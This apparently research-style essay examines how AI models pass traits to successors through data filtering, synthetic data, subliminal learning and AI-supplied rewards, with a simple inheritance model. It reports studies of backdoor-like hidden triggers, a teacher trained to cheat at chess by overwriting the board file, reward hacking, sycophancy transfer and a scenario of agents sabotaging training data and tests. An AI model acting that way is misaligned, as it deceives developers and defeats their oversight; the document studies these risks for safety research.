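Stricter selection produces a larger shift. Wordiness rises by 0.16 standard deviations if the developer keeps the top half of the pool, and by 0.52 if only the top 1% is kept. Cheap judge models make it practical to sort through far more candidates, so the same slight bias can have a larger effect than before.

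Real traits are usually related to quality. If wordiness had a correlation of 0.4 with quality, the judge's top 10% would be 0.96 standard deviations wordier than the pool. A selector that followed the criterion exactly would account for 0.70 of this, and the judge's leaning toward wordiness would account for the other 0.26. A developer who saw only the total might wrongly attribute all of it to the criterion or all of it to the judge.

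### Natural selection, breeding and mate choice

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) was an early attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many different systems, reuse the architectures and datasets that work, and copy whatever succeeds. AI systems might also pass on their traits by designing new systems and creating the data to train them.

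Hendrycks also predicts that competition between companies, and between militaries, will favour selfish systems. He calls a system selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that follows the rule "never break the law", so it will tend to do better and its design will tend to spread.

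One objection is that developers choose which systems to keep, as breeders choose which dogs to breed. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?*, the main published reply, that AI development so far resembles breeding more than natural selection. A breeder can favour docile animals, which is roughly the opposite of what Hendrycks expects. Boudry's 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI is not about to go feral*, still warns of a grave danger to human societies if AI systems evolve without human supervision.

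Hendrycks anticipated the objection and gives the distinction little weight. People who are formally in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their selection follows the market. And if one developer breeds unselfish systems, another may breed selfish ones that outcompete them.

This dispute is mostly about whether developers are free to set the human criterion, Cov(*h*, *z*), as they like. AI-shaped selection is the other part of the split. It could occur in a company under no commercial pressure, and it doesn't favour selfishness in particular, since a judge might equally favour polite answers or semicolons. The breeding comparison therefore counts against Hendrycks's prediction about selfish systems but not against AI-shaped selection. Buckley and Burgess were breeders, and their flocks diverged without anyone wanting them to.

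In one respect, neither comparison fits. Bakewell was not part of the flock he bred, so changes in the flock didn't change him. The nearest case in biology is probably mate choice. A peahen that prefers long tails tends to have sons with long tails and daughters with the same preference. The geneticist Ronald Fisher argued that tail length and the preference for it could then increase each other over many generations. Biologists still disagree about how often this happens, and it needs fairly special conditions, but it can happen only when the selectors belong to the same line of descent as whatever they select.

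The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks offered verbal arguments where a formal model would have been very useful. The same complaint applies to most claims that AI systems will pass their faults on to their successors.

### Biased people and biased models

A defender of the tool view can accept the judge example but question whether it shows anything new. Human raters also have biases, and may give higher marks to confident answers or to answers that agree with them. A simple filter that drops pages with too few full stops will drop a lot of poetry. A human judge with the same slight preference for wordiness as the one in the example would have produced the same numbers.

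This reply is correct for a single round of selection. The varied preferences of a crowd of raters partly cancel out, while a thousand copies of one model share the same preferences. This is a difference of degree, because raters who follow the same badly written guide also share a bias. Which group is more biased on the kinds of material that developers actually sort has to be measured, and some studies of judge models address this.

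A model's biases differ from those of a human rater or a fixed filter because they come from its own training, which earlier models helped to shape. A rater who likes long answers this year will probably like them next year, whatever the latest model was like, and a filter that drops poetry will go on dropping the same amount until someone edits it. But if a model used as a judge makes its successor wordier, and that successor becomes the next judge, it may favor long answers more strongly than the last judge did.

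The successor may also lean less than its predecessor. In the illustration, the judge's leaning of 0.2 makes the kept documents 0.34 standard deviations wordier. Suppose half of that shift survives training, so that the successor's own writing is 0.17 standard deviations wordier than it would have been. Suppose also that a model's writing habits carry over to its judging at half strength. The successor's leaning is then about 0.09, less than half of its predecessor's, and after a few more generations it almost disappears.

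If both shares were 80% instead of 50%, the successor's leaning would be 0.22, slightly larger than the original, and the trait would grow. So the same kind of judge could start a trend or leave a trace that soon disappears, even with the same leaning. The outcome depends on how much survives training, how closely a model's judgements follow its behaviour, and how strict the selection is.

Some inheritance would occur even if humans did all the selecting, though presumably less than with judge models. People who work with a model every day may come to like its style, and model-written text ends up on the web, where even a human team will collect it to train the next model.

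### When deviations fade and when they grow

Price's equation covers a single step. As Frank points out, following a population through many rounds takes further assumptions about what happens in each one. The simplest useful assumption is that each successor inherits a fixed share of its predecessor's deviation, and that each round of development adds some more:

*d*(*t* + 1) = *r* · *d*(*t*) + *b*

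Here *d*(*t*) is how far model *t* deviates, on one trait, from what its developers intended. The factor *r* is the share of that deviation that passes to the successor after people have corrected what they noticed. The term *b* is the new deviation that each generation adds, whether from a careless grading guide, a flawed test or a quirk of training. If the selector had no connection to the earlier models, *r* would be 0.

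The table starts from a model with no deviation and gives the result in multiples of *b*.

| *r* | After 3 generations | After 10 | After 30 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | none |
| 1.05 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 66.4 | none |

If *r* is below 1, the deviation approaches a limit of *b* / (1 − *r*), where each generation loses as much as it adds. If *r* is 1 or more, the deviation grows without limit, steadily at 1 and at an increasing rate above 1.

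In the epidemic comparison, *r* is the trait's reproduction number. Suppose developers find the source of a fault after ten generations and remove it, so that *b* becomes zero. At *r* = 0.5, the remaining deviation halves with each new model. At *r* = 0.9, halving it takes about seven models. At *r* = 1.05, the deviation keeps growing until the developers reduce *r* itself, for example by changing the selector.

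Hendrycks counts any resemblance between generations as enough for evolution to apply. That may be right as a matter of definition, but in the model, at *r* = 0.1, the deviation never exceeds about 1.1*b*, barely more than a developer would face with no inheritance. Hendrycks writes that meeting the conditions makes the risk "a question of degree", and in the model the degree matters a great deal.

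*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation of AI agents inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it. In this account, a misaligned agent might deliberately tamper with training data or the system that supplies rewards so that its successor is misaligned too, and might also sabotage the tests that would have revealed this.

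Tampering with the data raises the share of misalignment that passes on, and sabotaging the tests reduces the share that people correct, so both increase *r*. Pistillo and colleagues say that misalignment would compound in such a cycle, but inheritance alone isn't enough for that. At *r* = 0.9, a fault is highly heritable but still levels off. Misalignment keeps growing only if *r* reaches 1 for the particular kind that does the damage.

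The model is highly simplified. Its *r* and *b* are constant, although in practice both would change whenever a company changed its methods. Each round also adds a deviation in the same direction. If *b* were as likely to be negative as positive, the additions would partly cancel out.

Growth without limit is also unrealistic. When both shares in the judge example are 80%, even a judge that selected only for wordiness could raise wordiness by only 1.755 standard deviations, because it is limited to what is in the pool. If every generation selects from a similar pool, the leaning settles at about 0.51. By then the judge's correlation with quality has dropped from 0.98 to 0.89, which a routine check would be much more likely to catch. Developers who respond to visible faults would in effect lower *r* as *d* grows. Such corrections give little protection against traits that don't show up in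 the checks.

A real successor has many parents, since it learns from human-written text, the output of several models and programs that check answers. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* notes that the standard equation is limited by its assumptions about how offspring correspond to parents, and a single *r* hides the same difficulty. If two judge models with opposite leanings each chose half of the data, their leanings would roughly cancel, but two judges from the same family might well reinforce each other.

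AI can also lower *r*. The same models that pass on some of their tendencies also help people search for faults, and they may get better at finding them. A model that doesn't understand its own workings might be unable to reproduce its tendencies even if it tried. That would lower *r* but could raise *b*, because an inaccurate copy is a new deviation.

Nobody has measured *r*, and a few generations of models might not be enough to estimate it. After three generations, the deviation is 2.7*b* at *r* = 0.9 and 3.2*b* at *r* = 1.05. These are hard to tell apart without a very accurate value for *b*, even though the deviation eventually levels off at *r* = 0.9 and keeps growing at *r* = 1.05. For now, it is more practical to study the separate links that make up *r*, starting with how much of one model's character reaches another through the data.

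## When models filter and write the training data

Data has the longest public record of any link between a model and its successor. A model can affect its successor's data by choosing among documents that people wrote, or by writing new ones. Developers have done both for years, and researchers have tested how much of the first model's character passes to the successor.

### From a sample of labels to the whole web

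In one well-documented case, Meta used Llama 2 to help choose the training data for its successor, Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team described its requirements for web documents and asked the chat version of Llama 2 whether a sample of documents met them. To save computing power, the team then trained a much smaller model, DistilRoberta, on Llama 2's answers and had it score every document. The team chose the overall data mix by testing candidate mixes on small models. The final mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

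*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the same method in more detail. Llama 3 rated the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. A small classifier learned to predict these ratings and then scored 15 trillion tokens of web text. The team published the pages that scored at least 3, which totaled 1.3 trillion tokens, as FineWeb-Edu.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Scoring instructions | People, after trying several formats |
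| Scores for the 460,000 sample pages | Llama 3 |
| Which version of the classifier to use | A fixed rule: the best match with Llama 3 on 50,000 held-out pages |
| Scores for all other pages | The classifier |
| Cut-off of 3 | People, after comparing models trained with different cut-offs |
| Share of FineWeb-Edu in a later model's data | People |

People made only a few of these decisions, but those few were important. To stop Llama 3 from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers, the team told it to focus on school-level knowledge. For a later model, *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu helped most on academic tests, while a more conversational dataset helped on common-sense ones. Its developers tried several ratios and chose 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% conversational data.

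The rule for choosing the classifier is the weak point. The classifier's keep-or-drop decisions scored 82% on a standard accuracy measure, but a decision counted as correct if it agreed with Llama 3. If Llama 3 consistently overrated some kind of page, a classifier that copied the mistake would have scored better than one that avoided it.

The filter changed the models trained on its output. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on a broad exam and 57% on a set of science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model was also better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, and worse at predicting Reddit posts. The filtered pages contained more education and history, and less business, entertainment and travel. Most of these changes presumably follow from the team's instructions. In terms of Price's equation, these figures measure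 the whole selection effect but don't separate the human criterion from Llama 3's own leanings.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, came closer to separating them. They had a model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the effect was larger for two similar classifiers. Depending on the classifier, about 5–7% of the documents moved from a score of 2 or less to above the usual cut-off. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Some of the increase may be legitimate, since a well-organised page can teach better than a messy one with the same facts, but a filter for educational value probably shouldn't reward an encyclopedic tone this much.

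They also gave the FineWeb-Edu instructions to human raters, whose scores for 100 documents averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. That gap probably overstates the usual difference, because the researchers had picked the documents whose scores changed most after rewriting. And if a model scores every page too high by the same amount, developers can raise the cut-off.

The same problem appears when developers switch models. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that at the same cut-off, Google's Gemma keeps more documents than Llama, which keeps more than Mistral. The models' rankings of the documents had a correlation of 0.83. Adjusting each model's cut-off would equalise the number of documents kept, but the models would still disagree about which documents are better. As with the judge that slightly favoured wordiness, the correlation can't show whether that disagreement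 is random or a consistent preference.

### Writing the data

In the other route, a developer gives a model a prompt, often with source material such as a web page to rephrase, and the model writes a training example. A program or another model then discards the examples that fail a check. Developers now use this technique on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) notes that the makers of one dataset rephrased two trillion tokens.

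That study compared prompts, generator models and source texts. The prompt had the largest effect on the scores of the models trained on the generated text, and generators with more than 10 billion parameters were not always necessary. This supports the view that AI remains a tool, since the instructions people wrote mattered more than the model that followed them. But the study compared only performance, not the behaviors that each generator might pass on to the models trained on its text.

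Developers often use yet another model to check such data. SYNTH, a corpus for training models entirely on synthetic text, scored very well when its developers graded it with a model called Propella-1. *It's All Training* (2026) explains that they wondered whether Propella-1 simply favoured encyclopedic writing, so they also graded SYNTH with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. SYNTH again came first, with 2.23 points against 1.72 for the best web data and 1.64 for text from Wikipedia. An encyclopedic style can't fully explain this result, because Wikipedia scored lower. But the FineWeb-Edu classifier also gives higher scores to encyclopedic rewrites, so it was a poor choice for ruling out that bias.

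### Subliminal learning

A person who reads enough rephrased web pages might notice a stylistic habit. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on traits through data in which a reader would see no sign of them. They called this subliminal learning and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave a model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers (23–38% of them) and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these numbers, without the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than before training. A control student, trained the same way on numbers from a model without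 the instruction, did not show this shift. The researchers found similar effects with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Misaligned behaviour could also pass from teacher to student.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to preferences for people. A student based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in a Mistral model. It was sometimes reversed, with Qwen students becoming less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals.

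Reading the numbers wouldn't have helped. In one test, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. Earlier, when Cloud and colleagues asked a language model to identify the trait from the numbers, it also did little better than chance.

In these experiments, the researchers inspected and filtered the data, but the trait still got through, just as Thompson's back door got past anyone who read the compiler's source code. This weakens the argument that AI is still just a tool because people remain in control by inspecting the data and rejecting anything they don't want. Unlike Thompson's back door, though, an animal preference is easy to find by testing the student, provided that someone thinks to ask about animals.

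### Why the same starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, learning from a teacher's outputs moves a student in a direction aligned with the teacher if both began with the same parameters and certain other conditions hold.

A simplified version shows why the subject of the data hardly matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change *d*. For some set of prompts, let the matrix *J* describe how small changes in the parameters affect the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

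*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is *d* · *s* = *η*|*Jd*|², which can't be negative. So whatever the prompts are about, the step never points away from the teacher. It may be almost at right angles to the teacher's change, however, so the result doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass on. And if the student started from different parameters, its *J* would be different and the argument would no longer work.

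That fits the early evidence. A preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to Qwen. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transfer between Qwen and an Olmo model, in either direction, and concluded that they don't.

Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker than transfer within the same model. They worked mainly with Pythia models of 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and their preference typically increased by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, typically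 by 0.8 points.

The training method made a big difference. Developers often train a student on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain much more information than the text alone. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities cover words like "bear" even where the text never mentions one. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation in a related test, transfer dropped sharply.

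### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the experiments' use of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the model's own parameters. When they trained all the parameters, subliminal learning disappeared. The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt (the standing instruction) used in its training, but in 13% without it. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

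Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the first point. After tuning the learning rate for each setting, they found that a student with the smallest add-on named the cat in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trainable. But the fully trainable student also acquired the preference when it had far more data, and repeating the same examples did not replace the need for new ones. Since companies train on far more data than academics do, training all the parameters is less of a safeguard than it first appeared.

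Varying that data may be a better safeguard. In most of these experiments, one biased teacher produced all the data the student learned from. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that mixing data from several teachers, or just paraphrasing the prompts, mostly suppressed the effect.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student model could pick up more serious traits from its teacher than a liking for owls. The researchers altered a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the file that stored the board. A student then learned from the teacher's probabilities on 100,000 number sequences. It tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model and at most 7% for control students. In another experiment, the teacher answered in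 French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A developer who tested that student only on prompts without women's names would have missed this behavior.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed an owl preference through ten generations. Each new model was a fresh copy of the original Qwen, trained on filtered numbers generated by the previous model. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate dropped to 55.6% in the next generation, then fell more slowly to 21.1% in the tenth. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average, which would be an *r* of about 0.9 in the inheritance model.

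This is only a rough guide to *r* in real development. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers because unusually many of their answers passed the filter, and in another line, where few answers passed, the trait died out. Nobody was trying to correct the models either, and correction would have lowered *r*. But the rate may understate what the models inherited. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the original teachers.

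### Choosing without writing

In all of these experiments the teacher produced the data. A filter only picks from what is already there, so it has less room to leave a trace. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that picking can be enough. They started with existing datasets in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. For each pair, they measured how much an instruction such as "respond in Spanish" increased a teacher's preference for the better answer:

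*score* = [log *P*(preferred | instruction) − log *P*(rejected | instruction)] − [log *P*(preferred) − log *P*(rejected)]

They trained students only on the highest-scoring pairs. The original dataset contained no Spanish, yet the students answered in Spanish.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by adding up many small effects. If each of 10,000 examples pushes a model one unit in a random direction along some trait, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 100 units. If selection adds a consistent push of 0.05 units per example, those pushes add up to 500 units. No single example looks suspicious, because its random push is 20 times larger than the consistent one.

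These effects do pass between unrelated models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a small Olmo model to select pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for misalignment. The selected pairs increased the chosen trait in all five student models, four of which were unrelated to the selector. The study's method could also use the data to recover prompts that describe the hidden trait, which gives some hope for inspection.

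However, the researchers had deliberately selected for these traits, which makes this closer to sabotage than to a judge model's unnoticed habits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, removed the deliberate element. They took 8,000 photographs with human-written captions and made eight versions of each that differed slightly in cropping, brightness and colour. Models trained to prefer owls then chose the version of each photograph that best fitted its caption, without being asked to consider owls. New students learned to caption the chosen images.

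Qwen3-VL, one of the four models tested, picked the owl from eight animals in 39.1% of answers after training on images chosen by an owl-preferring model, compared with 28.6% when a neutral model had chosen the images. The other three picked it only 0.5–1.3 percentage points more often, although the probability they gave to "owl" rose in every case. Kim and colleagues also trained students on randomly chosen images, and the students trained on the owl-preferring model's choices showed a stronger preference for owls in 235 of 240 comparisons. In two of the models, the students then passed the preference on to a second generation through captions they wrote.

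This is a nearly pure case of AI-shaped selection, because the pool and the criterion were the same and only the selectors' dispositions differed. The effect was small, even though the selectors had learned to answer "owl" every time and shared a starting point with their students.

### Model collapse

A better-known worry is that models will deteriorate if they learn from each other's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that repeated training on model-generated data makes rare content disappear, a process they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that this happens if each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data. They found no collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original human data, and proved for a simple statistical model that the error stays bounded.

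Suppose each model learns just one number, the average sentence length in its training data, and then writes a new batch of text with that average. Each batch has random sampling error. If every batch replaces the last one, the errors add up, and after ten rounds the variance of the total error is 10 times what it was after the first. If the batches accumulate instead, the new error in round *t* counts for 1/*t* of the average and adds 1/*t*² times the first-round variance. The variance is then 1.55 times its first value after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that value.

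The same remedy works less well against a consistent bias. Suppose each model's sentences average one word longer than those it learned from. After ten rounds, the average is nine words too long if each batch replaces the last, and about 1.9 words too long if the batches accumulate. Accumulation slows the drift but sets no limit on it. In practice, the drift may stop for other reasons. Vo and colleagues report that when Roe and colleagues followed seven traits through repeated training in 2026, the traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

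Keeping human data also protects only against biases absent from that data. If a model has filtered the human-written text, what remains reflects the model's leanings too. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, all the photographs and captions came from people, and the students still acquired the owl preference.

### How much of this happens in production

Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public evidence that the leading companies are close to handing all of the generation and filtering of pretraining data to AI. The companies rarely publish which model did the filtering, its instructions or the cut-offs, so the best evidence about filters comes from open datasets. That evidence supports the modest claim that filters used in practice favour certain styles, and that developers have trained models on the data those filters kept. It is unknown how much of a finished model's style comes from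 this filtering, because the tests of filters didn't give different models the same instructions and then compare the behaviour of successors trained on the data each one chose.

There is no comparable evidence that hidden traits such as a tendency to cheat have spread this way between commercial models. The experiments show that it is possible, but mostly when the trait is extreme, the data comes from a single source, and the teacher and student share a starting point. Pretraining usually meets none of these conditions. A new base model starts from random parameters and learns from a mixture of many sources, so a preference in the model that filtered its data would probably have a very weak effect on it, if any.

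Post-training matches the experiments more closely, because developers often make several versions of a model from one base, and one version may write the answers another learns from. They may also train a smaller model on a larger one's probabilities, the method that most reliably transferred preferences between different models. Quality checks would catch a teacher model that writes bad answers, but the answers in the number experiments had nothing wrong with them.

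## When models supply the reward

A model can influence its successor more directly through reward than through data. A data filter usually acts once, on existing text, while a reward acts on answers the successor writes itself. Each round of training then changes what the successor writes in the next.

### How a reward changes a model

In a typical round of reinforcement learning, the successor writes several answers to the same prompt, and a selector scores each one. Training makes answers that score above the group's average slightly more probable and the others slightly less probable. The developer repeats this with new prompts, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

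Small advantages compound quickly under this procedure. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of answers and each round multiplies its odds by 1.01. Nobody comparing one round with the next would see a difference, but after 500 rounds the habit appears in 59% of answers, and after 1,000 in more than 99%.

An experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) happened to produce a rise of the same size. The researchers trained a model on creative writing, using scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The model reasoned in text before answering, and the share of these reasoning texts that named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59% during training. Most reward models score only the final answer, so this habit probably spread because it tended to accompany answers that scored well.

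Developers usually also penalise the successor for moving too far from its starting point. With such a penalty, the best possible result of training follows a simple formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*R* / *β*)

*R* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If one answer scores a point more than another, its odds against the other rise about sevenfold when *β* is 0.5, and about 22,000-fold when *β* is 0.1. Real training stops well short of this, but in the formula, how much a selector's leaning matters depends on *β*, which people choose.

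Unwanted habits were common even when all the preferences came from people. A reward hack is a way of scoring well without doing what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form. Reward models pick up patterns in human preferences, and training then makes answers longer and longer. Some reasoning models pad their reasoning with "stalling tokens", which look like deep thought but only keep the score high. The reward model isn't the only cause, because training directly on preferences without one can lead to similar padding.

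### One principle, from sentence to successor

In 2022, Anthropic replaced some of its human raters with a model. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles about harmful answers. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using principles drawn at random, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a feedback model compared pairs of answers. It made all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still made 135,296 for helpfulness.

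One of the principles asks which answer is less harmful and tells the feedback model to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It reaches the successor in four steps:

1. People write the sentence.
2. The feedback model reads it together with a conversation and two possible answers, A and B, and gives each answer a probability. This is its interpretation of the sentence in that case. Suppose it gives A 70%.
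3. A preference model, which is a kind of reward model, learns from these probabilities. To match this one, it has to score A higher than B by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.
4. The successor trains on the preference model's scores. With *β* at 0.5, the formula above multiplies its odds of giving A instead of B by up to 5.4.

A slight preference in the second step can have a large effect in the fourth. Suppose that when two answers are equally harmless, the feedback model gives a 55% probability to the one that consoles the user. Their scores then differ by only 0.20, but the odds of the consoling answer can rise by half if *β* is 0.5, and more than sevenfold if it is 0.1.

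Bai and colleagues found that models they trained for too long gave overly harsh answers, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth.

The team also noticed that when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100%. Successors then learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better, and it kept the target difference in score for any comparison to at most ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. People could therefore limit how much each judgement counted without knowing which way the feedback model was biased.

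### Who decides what "friendly" means

On the tool view, the important fact is that people wrote the principles and could rewrite them. When Bai and colleagues changed some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated reactions, the answers seemed to improve. The principles, sixteen sentences in all, are also much easier to examine than tens of thousands of human labels, whose combined effect no one can summarise.

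Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions. Their instructions had asked for the less harmful answer, and a refusal is harmless. The model trained with AI feedback, which was based on written principles, was almost never evasive. Using a model to compare answers seems to have brought the result closer to what the developers wanted. But the developers had also changed the instructions, and human raters with better instructions might have done just as well.

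Defenders of the selection view can best reply that so few sentences leave a great deal undecided. The feedback model made more than 11,000 comparisons for each principle on average. The feedback model, rather than anyone at Anthropic, determined how friendly the reply to each racist question should be, using an idea of friendliness from its own training. Rewriting the principle doesn't remove this dependence on the model, because a model has to interpret the new sentence too.

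This shows that the model had room to influence the result, but its own leanings may not have produced the stock phrases. The principle asked for friendliness, and a person applying it literally might also have preferred the consoling answers. To separate the effect of the model's leanings from that of the principle, researchers would need to have a second feedback model judge the same pairs of answers under the same principles, then train a second successor on its choices.

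### Models that judge themselves

In early 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University removed the separate judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a version of Llama 2 wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of five, using a guide that people had written. It then trained on pairs of its best and worst answers, and the resulting model wrote and scored the answers in the next round. Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10% to about 20%.

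The average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. In this case the previous generation did the selecting, so a preference for length could have passed from model to model and grown stronger. But the scoring guide gave points for covering more of the question, and training on human preferences also tends to make answers longer. Even the improvement in quality is hard to assess, because GPT-4 judged those comparisons and tended to favour long answers.

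Later methods gave the judge more guidance. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its reasoning models the text of human-written safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. A judge model then scores each answer against the policy, and this score becomes the reward, according to BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety. The policy therefore shapes the successor both as text it learns and as the standard the judge applies. Melody Guan and colleagues, who wrote the full paper, hid the successor's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning because rewarding the reasoning might have taught the model to write deceptive reasoning.

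### Rubrics and practice environments

A rubric leaves even less to interpretation. It breaks a standard into items, such as whether a medical answer tells the user to call an ambulance, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, has 48,562 such items, which 262 physicians helped write. Two quite different judges should often agree when the rubric is this specific.

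But few developers can afford to hire hundreds of experts for every subject. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer, and used scores based on these rubrics to train another model. Rubrics make the marking more predictable, but here a model chooses the criteria. If that model tends to leave something out, such as whether the answer admits uncertainty, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will ignore it.

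In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model Kimi K2 compare its own answers with one another under a set of rubrics. The developers kept updating K2's judgement with evidence from tasks whose answers a program could check. Yuan and colleagues' judge had no such outside evidence after its initial training. Moonshot still warns in its technical report that the rubrics may favour confident answers to ambiguous questions, partly because they discourage hedged answers. A human judge who followed the same rubrics would presumably favour confident answers too, so this bias comes from the rubrics.

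Models also build the environments in which their successors earn rewards. An environment for a coding agent might contain a task, some files, a set of tools and a program that checks the result. The builder's choices determine which skills the successor will practise and which shortcuts the checking program will miss. Toner and colleagues report that a workshop participant used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than the participant could have made alone. If reviewing each one took twenty minutes, one person would need more than eight working weeks to review them all.

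A thousand environments from one model may also share the same weak points. A builder model that fails to protect the file of expected answers in one environment may do the same in hundreds, giving its successor hundreds of chances to learn to look there. People can catch this by reading the highest-scoring runs, if they recognise the shortcut. Skills that the builder left out are much harder to notice. No published study seems to have given different models the same instructions for building environments and then compared the successors trained in them.

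Pistillo and colleagues say leading companies have almost entirely handed the work of supplying the reward in post-training to AI, although people still set the higher-level direction. They warn about deliberate sabotage, but an ordinary AI judge can be biased without any such intent, and researchers have measured some of these biases directly.

### Whether judges favour their own kind

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng tested in 2024 whether language models prefer their own writing. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge summaries written by themselves, each other and people. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The models also tended to score their own summaries higher when human raters saw no difference in quality. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own work better, the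 models' preference for it grew stronger.

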